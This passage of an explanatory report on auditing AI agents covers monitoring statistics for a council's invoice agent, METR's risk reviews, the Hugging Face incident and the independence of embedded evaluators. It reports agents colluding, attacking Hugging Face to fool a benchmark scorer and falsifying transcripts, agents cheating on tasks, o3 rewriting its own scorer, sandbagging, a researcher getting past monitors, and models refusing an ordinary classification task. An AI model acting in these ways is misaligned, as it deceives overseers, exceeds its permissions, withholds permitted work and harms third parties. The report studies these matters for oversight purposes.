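per recheck. The alarm requires a logarithm of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the test needs about 3.00 / 0.00406 ≈ 740 rechecks on average. At 200 a month, that is nearly four months. In practice the average is closer to 900, or four and a half months, because each error multiplies the score by five and the last one usually takes it well past 20. If the agent makes 8,000 payments a month, it would make about 140 more incorrect payments in that time than it would have at the old rate.

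Checking 1,000 payments a month would cut the average delay to less than a month. At £4 per check, the monthly cost would rise from £800 to £4,000.

Monitors detect larger changes sooner. In simulations by deVadoss, a similar monitor took an average of 55 cases to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 20%. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm within 1,000 cases of the change in 45% of the simulations.

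The estimate of 740 also assumes that the error rate rises on the day testing starts. After 1,000 rechecks at the old rate, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.09. If the error rate rose then, detecting the change would take more than 1,300 further rechecks on average, because the score would be starting from a lower point. The council could reset the score to 1 whenever it fell below 1, but it would then be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

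*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out that the chance of an error must also be no higher than 0.1% for each case, whatever happened in the cases before it. A long-run average of 0.1% isn't enough. If one outdated price list caused several errors in the same week, the score could reach 20 even though the average over the year was normal. The council would probably still want to know about the price list.

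The same method can let an auditor follow up suspicions without losing control of the error rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes audits in which the auditor chooses the next cases after seeing earlier results. For example, an auditor who found two doubtful payments to small builders could then check more payments to small builders.

### What continuous checking misses

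Some harms are too rare for sampling to catch in time. Suppose the agent sends one payment in 50,000 to a fraudster. At 8,000 payments a month, this happens about twice a year. The council rechecks only 2.5% of payments, so it would take about 20 years on average for its sample to include one. The approval gate for changes of bank account protects the council better against this kind of fraud.

Checking live cases also can't rule out behaviour that depends on conditions that haven't arisen. For example, the agent might skip delivery notes whenever more than 5,000 invoices are waiting. If the queue has never exceeded 2,000, rechecking live cases won't reveal this. An auditor could stage a test with a longer queue, but only if someone thinks of it, and the agent may recognise the test.

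Malicious code in a tool can also stay inactive until a particular input triggers it. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of the six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples, and 69% when explicitly told to check for safety. Months of normal operation wouldn't reveal the malicious code in the rest.

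### Do periodic audits still work?

Someone could object that all this monitoring is based on a misunderstanding of what a periodic audit is for. The auditor only has to establish that the council handles changes to the agent properly, not certify every version. If the council tests each change and reverses the bad ones, an annual audit can support confidence in versions that don't exist yet.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) urge auditors to examine the process as well as the product, as regulators do for medicines and nuclear power, because nobody can tell from the finished product alone whether it is safe. They don't present process audits as a substitute for testing. They observe that in less than a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images, so a standard written for one version soon became inadequate.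 They want audits to continue over time.

The argument is convincing for changes the council makes itself. An auditor could randomly select 20 of the year's 60 edits to the agent's instructions and permissions and check whether someone approved and tested each one. The auditor would learn more about next month's agent this way than by checking another 600 invoices from last spring.

It is weaker for changes that bypass the council's procedures. Nobody submits a form when the provider compresses the model, the agent learns a bad habit or a building programme changes the mix of invoices. The council might have perfect paperwork for all 60 edits even if the error rate had risen fivefold for another reason.

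The auditor can test for this weakness by planting changes in a copy of the system without telling the monitoring staff. For example, they could switch to an older model, add a prejudiced note about a supplier to the memory and increase the share of part-deliveries. If the staff find all three within the time the council has promised, an annual audit can reasonably rely on them for changes of that kind. If they notice only the model switch, the council still cannot tell when its agent has learned to treat a supplier unfairly.

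## What have outside investigations of AI agents established?

The council could give an auditor its invoice agent's logs, memory and instructions, and let the auditor plant changes in a copy. Outsiders who investigate the agents of large AI companies rarely get that much access. Some have worked only from published documents, some have read confidential reports, and in July and August 2026 three researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading what its agents had written to each other. Investigators with more access made more specific findings, but even the three researchers at OpenAI couldn't find out why the agents behaved as they did.

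### What developers publish

The AI Agent Index shows what anyone can learn about an agent from public sources. Its latest edition, published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, its compilers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents they judged highly autonomous, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent's conduct.

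Anyone can check these counts against the same public sources, but the counts cover only what developers have disclosed. A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly without publishing the results, and a buyer can't distinguish that developer from one that tested nothing.

A published evaluation of the underlying model isn't enough to show the council how an agent built on it would behave. It might show that the model refuses to write malicious code, but not whether the agent would split a £9,000 payment to avoid an approval gate.

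### Checking a company's own argument

With access to confidential material, an outsider can ask whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR has done this several times for Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report, along with other materials. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places to improve it.

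METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. This was a judgment about the argument and doesn't mean the risk was high. Similarly, if the council had no data on small suppliers, an auditor could find its claim to treat them fairly unsupported without finding that it treated them unfairly.

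METR (2026) published both versions of its review, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see how its assessment changed. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated.

In August, Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. A reviewer who read only the company's written case during those months would probably have missed the gap too, because its writers didn't know about it. On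 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of the report's sections on misalignment and automated research.

### Agents inside four companies

METR could test the models itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether agents at these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that operates without people knowing about it or having allowed it. It looked separately at the agents' abilities, their motives and the opportunities that the companies' safeguards left them.

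METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an agent would need to avoid discovery.

The evidence on motive includes 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. METR took them from published safety reports, companies' private accounts and its own tests, and rated each on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed. *Deceptiveness* covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. The invoice agent would be overreaching if it knowingly split a payment to get around the £5,000 limit, and it would also be rated as deceptive if it then told staff that an officer had approved the full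 amount.

The 44 incidents show that such behaviour happens, but not how often, because the list omits runs in which nothing went wrong. A company that watches its agents closely and reports frankly will also contribute more incidents than one that does neither. The list is therefore a poor basis for ranking companies, and METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between them.

METR's own tests did produce a rate. In at least 16% of apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, the agent had cheated. If an agent appeared to succeed in half of its runs on such tasks, its honest success rate would be at most

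0.50 × (1 − 0.16) = 42%

The true rate could be lower still, because any cheating that METR missed would count as success.

METR concluded that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. There is therefore much stronger evidence that agents are motivated to cheat on tasks than that they are motivated to start a lasting rogue deployment.

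On opportunity, METR found that companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. In a stress test at Anthropic, a METR researcher got past some of the monitors, though METR thought this would be very hard for current models. METR's confidence also depended on the models being unable to carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down where a monitor could read them. That may change if companies extend the looped design of GPT-6 Astra.

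Overall, METR judged that in February and March internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR didn't attach a probability to "plausibly". It expected agents to become substantially more capable of sustaining such a deployment within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

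The companies couldn't veto the report, but until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left the project without the public finding out. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers should put more weight on what the report contains than on what it leaves out, because a company could have withheld a type of incident that the report doesn't mention.

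### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some communicated through an improvised message board. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

At least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The delay shows how much METR's conclusion in May depended on there being an "active investigation". It doesn't contradict that conclusion, which concerned agents hiding from a company that was actively looking for them, whereas OpenAI had launched these agents itself.

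OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The initial plan was for two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to study more data. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI gave the access voluntarily, and the resulting report is 91 pages long.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) addresses seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

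OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample would tend to exaggerate how many agents had joined the attack, because an agent that used the board but stayed out of the attack would be less likely to appear in it. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for contact with the board. Some of these were also in the first set.

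The investigators also checked how complete their evidence was. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had captured a little over 90% of activity on the board.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them (58%) took part in the attack. That percentage understates how readily agents joined, because not all of them were active when the attack began. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, more than 90% soon took part. The 700 were only a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but most of those apparently never found the board. The 90% figure is the one to worry about if agents can easily contact one another,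 but it doesn't predict what they would do if the isolation worked.

### Why the agents attacked

The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, whereas according to the first reports they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions.

An estimated 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be attacked in the way the task requires, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right answers without completing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with the method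 they already had.

A record of the agents' actions alone would probably not have revealed this. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. Those records could show what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not what they had been discussing on OpenAI's systems for days beforehand.

The investigators' preliminary explanation is that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Much of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out real causes. But the explanation also fits how the agents spent their time. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board went into ways of fooling the scorer.

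Agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. At least 20% of those in the dataset showed clear interest in doing so, and a looser definition gave about 50%. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests of the technique, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. The investigators couldn't rule out tampering that erased its own traces, but they argue that if agents had got that far, they would have expected to find intermediate attempts, and they found none.

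Three people couldn't have read so much material in six days, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They expect its work contains errors they didn't catch. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Many outside auditors couldn't afford that unless the developer or a government provided the computing power.

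### Criticism of OpenAI's conditions

Critics praised the researchers but objected to calling the inquiry independent. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators could answer only the seven agreed questions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report and would decide whether to invite the same people back after another incident. The investigators couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that official plane crash investigators have, required by law if necessary.

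The investigators accept part of this criticism. They write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive claims, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also say OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

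The criticism is more convincing about the report's questions than about its answers. The report stressed that nearly all the agents present joined an attack they knew to be unethical, which a report written to please OpenAI would be unlikely to do. But the choice of questions favoured one explanation. OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark, and the investigators found that the benchmark's impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. They weren't allowed to investigate how training had produced the behaviour, even though one researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Readers could easily conclude that the benchmark was mostly to blame, when training might have contributed just as much.

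### What a fuller investigation would cover

METR had published its own list of questions on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of the list, an investigation should establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour, then trace its root causes. The table shows how far the Hugging Face inquiry could answer some of these questions.

| Question | Answer from the Hugging Face inquiry |
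|---|---|
| Which models were involved? | An internal research model (about 95% of the attacking agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | They came to believe that they had to deceive the scorer |
| Did different agents work together? | Yes, in projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | At least 96 falsified parts of their transcripts, in small tests |
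| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| Did their training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Would the developer's planned remedies work? | Out of scope |

Investigators can't answer the out-of-scope questions from transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. It also suggests *ablation* experiments, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they did a narrower one.

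The council couldn't retrain a model it rents, but it could run a similar experiment on the agent's memory. Suppose the agent holds a builder's invoices for 21 days on average, and its memory contains a note about the builder's past mistakes. The auditor could replay the same invoices many times in two copies of the agent, one with the note and one without. If the average wait fell to eight days without the note, the note would account for most of the delay. The experiment wouldn't explain why the agent wrote the note.

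In October, METR set out a two-part method for assessing the risk from agents. The assessor first surveys recorded misbehaviour, then tests whether that record understates the risk. The list of 44 incidents is an example of the first part. The second is necessary because a short list may only mean that nobody noticed other incidents.

For the invoice agent, suppose council staff recorded 12 cases last quarter in which the agent exceeded its instructions. The auditor slips 40 staged cases into the records they check, and they find 30 of them, or 75%. If they notice real cases at the same rate, the true number is about

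12 / 0.75 = 16

Allowing for sampling error in the 75%, it could be anywhere from about 14 to 20.

This estimate will be too low if real cases are harder to spot than staged ones. The auditor could test for that by altering the agent's log in 20 of the 40 staged cases to hide what happened. Suppose staff find 19 of the 20 cases with unaltered logs (95%) but only 11 of the 20 with altered logs (55%). From the 12 recorded cases, the auditor would then estimate about 13 real ones if the agent had concealed none, and about 22 if it had tried to conceal them all. If staff found none of the cases with altered logs, the auditor could not use the 12 recorded cases to set an upper limit on the true number.

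## How independent are the auditors, human and AI?

Suppose the council hires an outside firm to audit its invoice agent. The firm has no stake in the result, but its checking software runs on the same language model as the agent, and the firm relies on a log that council staff can edit. If a supplier hides an instruction in a delivery note and the agent follows it, the firm's software may follow it too, and the firm would then miss the fraud even though nobody had pressured it.

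Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is too crude for AI agents. They propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI and the agent share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent itself or the people who run it | The same model, instructions, tools, safety filters and hosting | Anyone, including the agent |
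| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The organisation running the agent, or its provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud host | A provider that invents a record before committing it to the log |
| 3 | A regulator or other third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No learned component, and fixed rules repeat the important checks | Only someone who defeats the protected hardware |

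An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. The council's firm gets 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its audit gets 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. A captured auditor will sign any opinion, and an honest one can be wrong if the records are false.

If either side won't disclose its components, the second grade can't be higher than 1. The firm could raise that grade by having a clerk recheck the important matches by hand, because a person shares none of the listed components with the agent. AI systems may gather evidence at any grade, but a named person must issue the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

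By these standards, the Hugging Face inquiry would get a grade of at most 1. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that powered some of the attacking agents, and worked from transcripts supplied by OpenAI, the developer under investigation. They still reported conduct that embarrassed OpenAI. A low grade doesn't make a finding false, but it should worry readers more when the finding is reassuring, because most of these weaknesses favour the auditee.

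### Shared blind spots

Suppose the invoice agent and the auditor's software each miss a fraction *p* of faulty invoices, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The chance that both miss the same invoice is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10%, the result is

- 1% when *ρ* = 0, because the misses are unrelated
- 5.5% when *ρ* = 0.5
- 10% when *ρ* = 1, because the auditor misses exactly what the agent misses

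Out of 1,000 faulty invoices, 10, 55 or 100 would get past both auditors. If 100 do, the council has paid for a second auditor that catches none of the faulty invoices the first one missed.

Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than it seems. If every pair among *n* auditors has correlation *ρ*, together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent auditors. With *ρ* = 0.5, this never reaches two, however many the council hires. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes. Putting *n* = 9 into the formula and setting the result to 2 gives 1 + 8*ρ* = 4.5, so *ρ* is about 0.44. A hundred such judges would be worth about 2.3. The judges in that study were scoring generated text, so the correlation might be different in an audit.

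The formula is also easy to misapply, because it describes only how precise an average of the auditors' verdicts is. A council that investigates whenever any of nine auditors raises an alarm needs to know how often all nine miss a fault, which can't be determined from the correlation between pairs alone. With *p* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.44, all nine would miss about 4.6% of faults if some faults are undetectable by any of them, as a hidden instruction that works on a whole model family might be. If faults simply vary in difficulty, the figure could be as low as 0.9%. Telling these cases apart requires testing at least three auditors on the same faults.

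Auditors can miss the same things even when they don't share a model. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. Similarly, two human auditors who have never met may both overlook the same well-forged delivery note.

### A calculated detection rate of 5.9%

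Ghanem and Al-Bander also consider a conventional internal audit, in which an in-house team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads ordinary provider logs. They calculate that this audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only types of fault that leave a trace in such logs.

They didn't measure this in any real audit. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, which leaves it able to catch only about 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assumed that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches:

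0.099 × 0.6 ≈ 5.9%

Other values they consider possible give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out what the human auditors would find on their own, so it is weak evidence of how good a real internal audit is.

In the same model, for the type of fault that each audit handles worst, an outside firm using the agent's own model family would surface 8.9% of cases, while an in-house team with entirely different technology and tamper-evident records would surface 51.6%. Buying different software would therefore help more than bringing in outsiders. But this assumes that the in-house team reports 60% of what it finds. If managers suppressed all but 10% of its findings, it would surface 8.6% of cases, slightly fewer than the outside firm.

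The comparison also exposes a weakness in counting only the lowest grade. The in-house team gets an overall grade of 1, yet in the model it does better than an audit with a 2 for all three grades, which surfaces 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a 2 for control may not be worth the same as a 2 for evidence. They therefore treat the lowest grade as a summary and require auditors to publish all three.

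### How well do AI systems detect misconduct?

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on transcripts from METR of agents working on software and AI research tasks. METR's human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour in 2025. Hall and Thompson gave them to two models from METR's original test, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and to three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

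When they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides how capable it is. Every AI auditor spotted the cheating in one transcript, where OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and had written in its chain of thought that the official scorer would be fooled.

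Agents that cheat rarely explain it so clearly, and those that write less reasoning will give auditors less evidence. The sandbagging examples were also somewhat artificial. Researchers typically produce them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then removing that instruction from its reasoning. An agent that underperforms without being told to may leave different evidence.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's instructions to keep the results comparable. Anyone using AI auditors should count refusals separately, because software that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" would report a clean record.

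Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, because catching more cases means sifting through more false alarms. They consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This works better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. If an auditor catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the estimated share of bad transcripts is

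(share flagged − 5%) / (80% − 5%)

If it flags 20% of the transcripts, the estimate is also 20%, and would drop only to 19.5% if the false-alarm rate were really 5.5%. But if it flags 5.75%, the estimate is 1%, and the same error in the false-alarm rate would reduce it to about 0.3%. The council could use this method to estimate how often its agent sends needless queries, but for fraudulent payments someone would have to check the flagged cases by hand.

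Hall and Thompson haven't yet tested whether a model goes easy on other models from the same company. The Hugging Face investigators noticed something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

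By the investigators' last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original. With that much text, people can check only a sample of what the AI auditor reports. The sample should include some transcripts the AI auditor passed as clean, since rereading only the flagged ones would not reveal what it missed.

### How much does an auditor need to see?

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier argument that *black-box* access, limited to inputs and outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. They add that *white-box* access, which lets the auditor examine the model's internals, isn't enough either if the company could have altered what it hands over.

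The experiments on models with hidden aims only partly support the earlier argument. Simple methods that used only model outputs failed on a model trained to resist questioning, but the best tool in AuditBench also used only outputs. More access lets an auditor try more methods, though some may be useless.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four assurance levels that link an auditor's access to how much confidence the findings deserve. An auditor at the lowest level has to trust much of what the company says, while one at the highest keeps checking for deliberate deception.

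For the council, the lowest level might mean spending two weeks on invoices chosen by the finance department. At the highest, the auditor could draw invoices at any time, without warning, and check them against bank records. The agent might pass both audits, but only the second result would be good evidence if the finance department had something to hide.

An audit's level of assurance is separate from the auditor's independence. A regulator could appoint a very independent auditor, with no ties to the council, but the audit would provide little assurance if the auditor had only a fortnight and a login.

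### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. They then had to agree on terms with the evaluators.

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is creating three tiers. Evaluators in the first do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third adds access like an employee's.

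METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can share information with them much as they would with a colleague. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

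The main exclusions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The exclusion of architecture could matter a great deal, because METR's conclusions in May relied partly on models having to write down any long reasoning. If Anthropic adopted an architecture that removed this need, METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's work better than its authority, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

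SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to keep Anthropic happy during the review that is supposed to establish SecureBio's credentials.

### OpenAI's four assessors

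OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during training). Each assessor's access depends on its task. The table compares these terms with those of METR and SecureBio at Anthropic.

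| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to the task | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
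| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After redaction |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results; approved staff | After redaction; nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI hasn't defined | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

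Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes both organisations at length. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
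4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan sabotage without leaving readable traces, finding no attempts in the records would be weak evidence that there were none. Apollo would do well to settle the fourth claim first, particularly since OpenAI itself found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less informative than an earlier model's.

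Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo had no log to prove it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, which would alert readers to a problem without telling them what it was.

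METR can set its own priorities and design experiments within the training run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce has six weeks now and expects about eight more in early 2027, with access to more models.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts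 Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms and discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are examining.

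The critics are right about the wording of the promise, since an employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. But METR can learn a lot about one training run from its checkpoints and transcripts without reading anyone's messages, so the narrower access may be adequate for that task. It is less adequate for finding problems nobody thought to include. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, something METR can examine at Anthropic.

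### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will fund the work directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. The two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025. TechInformed reported that the group would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and that Anthropic was one of Accenture's "select strategic partners".

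A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would clearly fail. Anthropic itself lists four conditions for evaluators: expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and economic and operational independence. It is hard to see how Accenture meets the last one.

Being paid by the organization it audits doesn't in itself disqualify an auditor, since companies pay their financial auditors too. Accenture's partnership with the company it audits is a bigger problem, because Accenture could lose far more than an audit fee if a harsh report damaged that relationship. The council would face the same problem if it hired the consultancy that had installed its invoice agent.

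METR depends on the companies for access but not for income. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and in August it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, some of which it plans to spend on risk assessments and incident investigations. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR, for example, has admitted that it considered its relations with companies when resisting redactions, and more money wouldn't remove that pressure.

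METR doesn't fit neatly on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The organizations it audits don't pay it, which puts it above a 2, but it has no enforceable right of access, so it can't get a 3.

Goodfire has the opposite problem from METR's, since its commercial value may create a tie. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If that is correct, the refusal is some evidence of independence, but a possible future offer would still give Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

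### Who decides what the public reads?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters.

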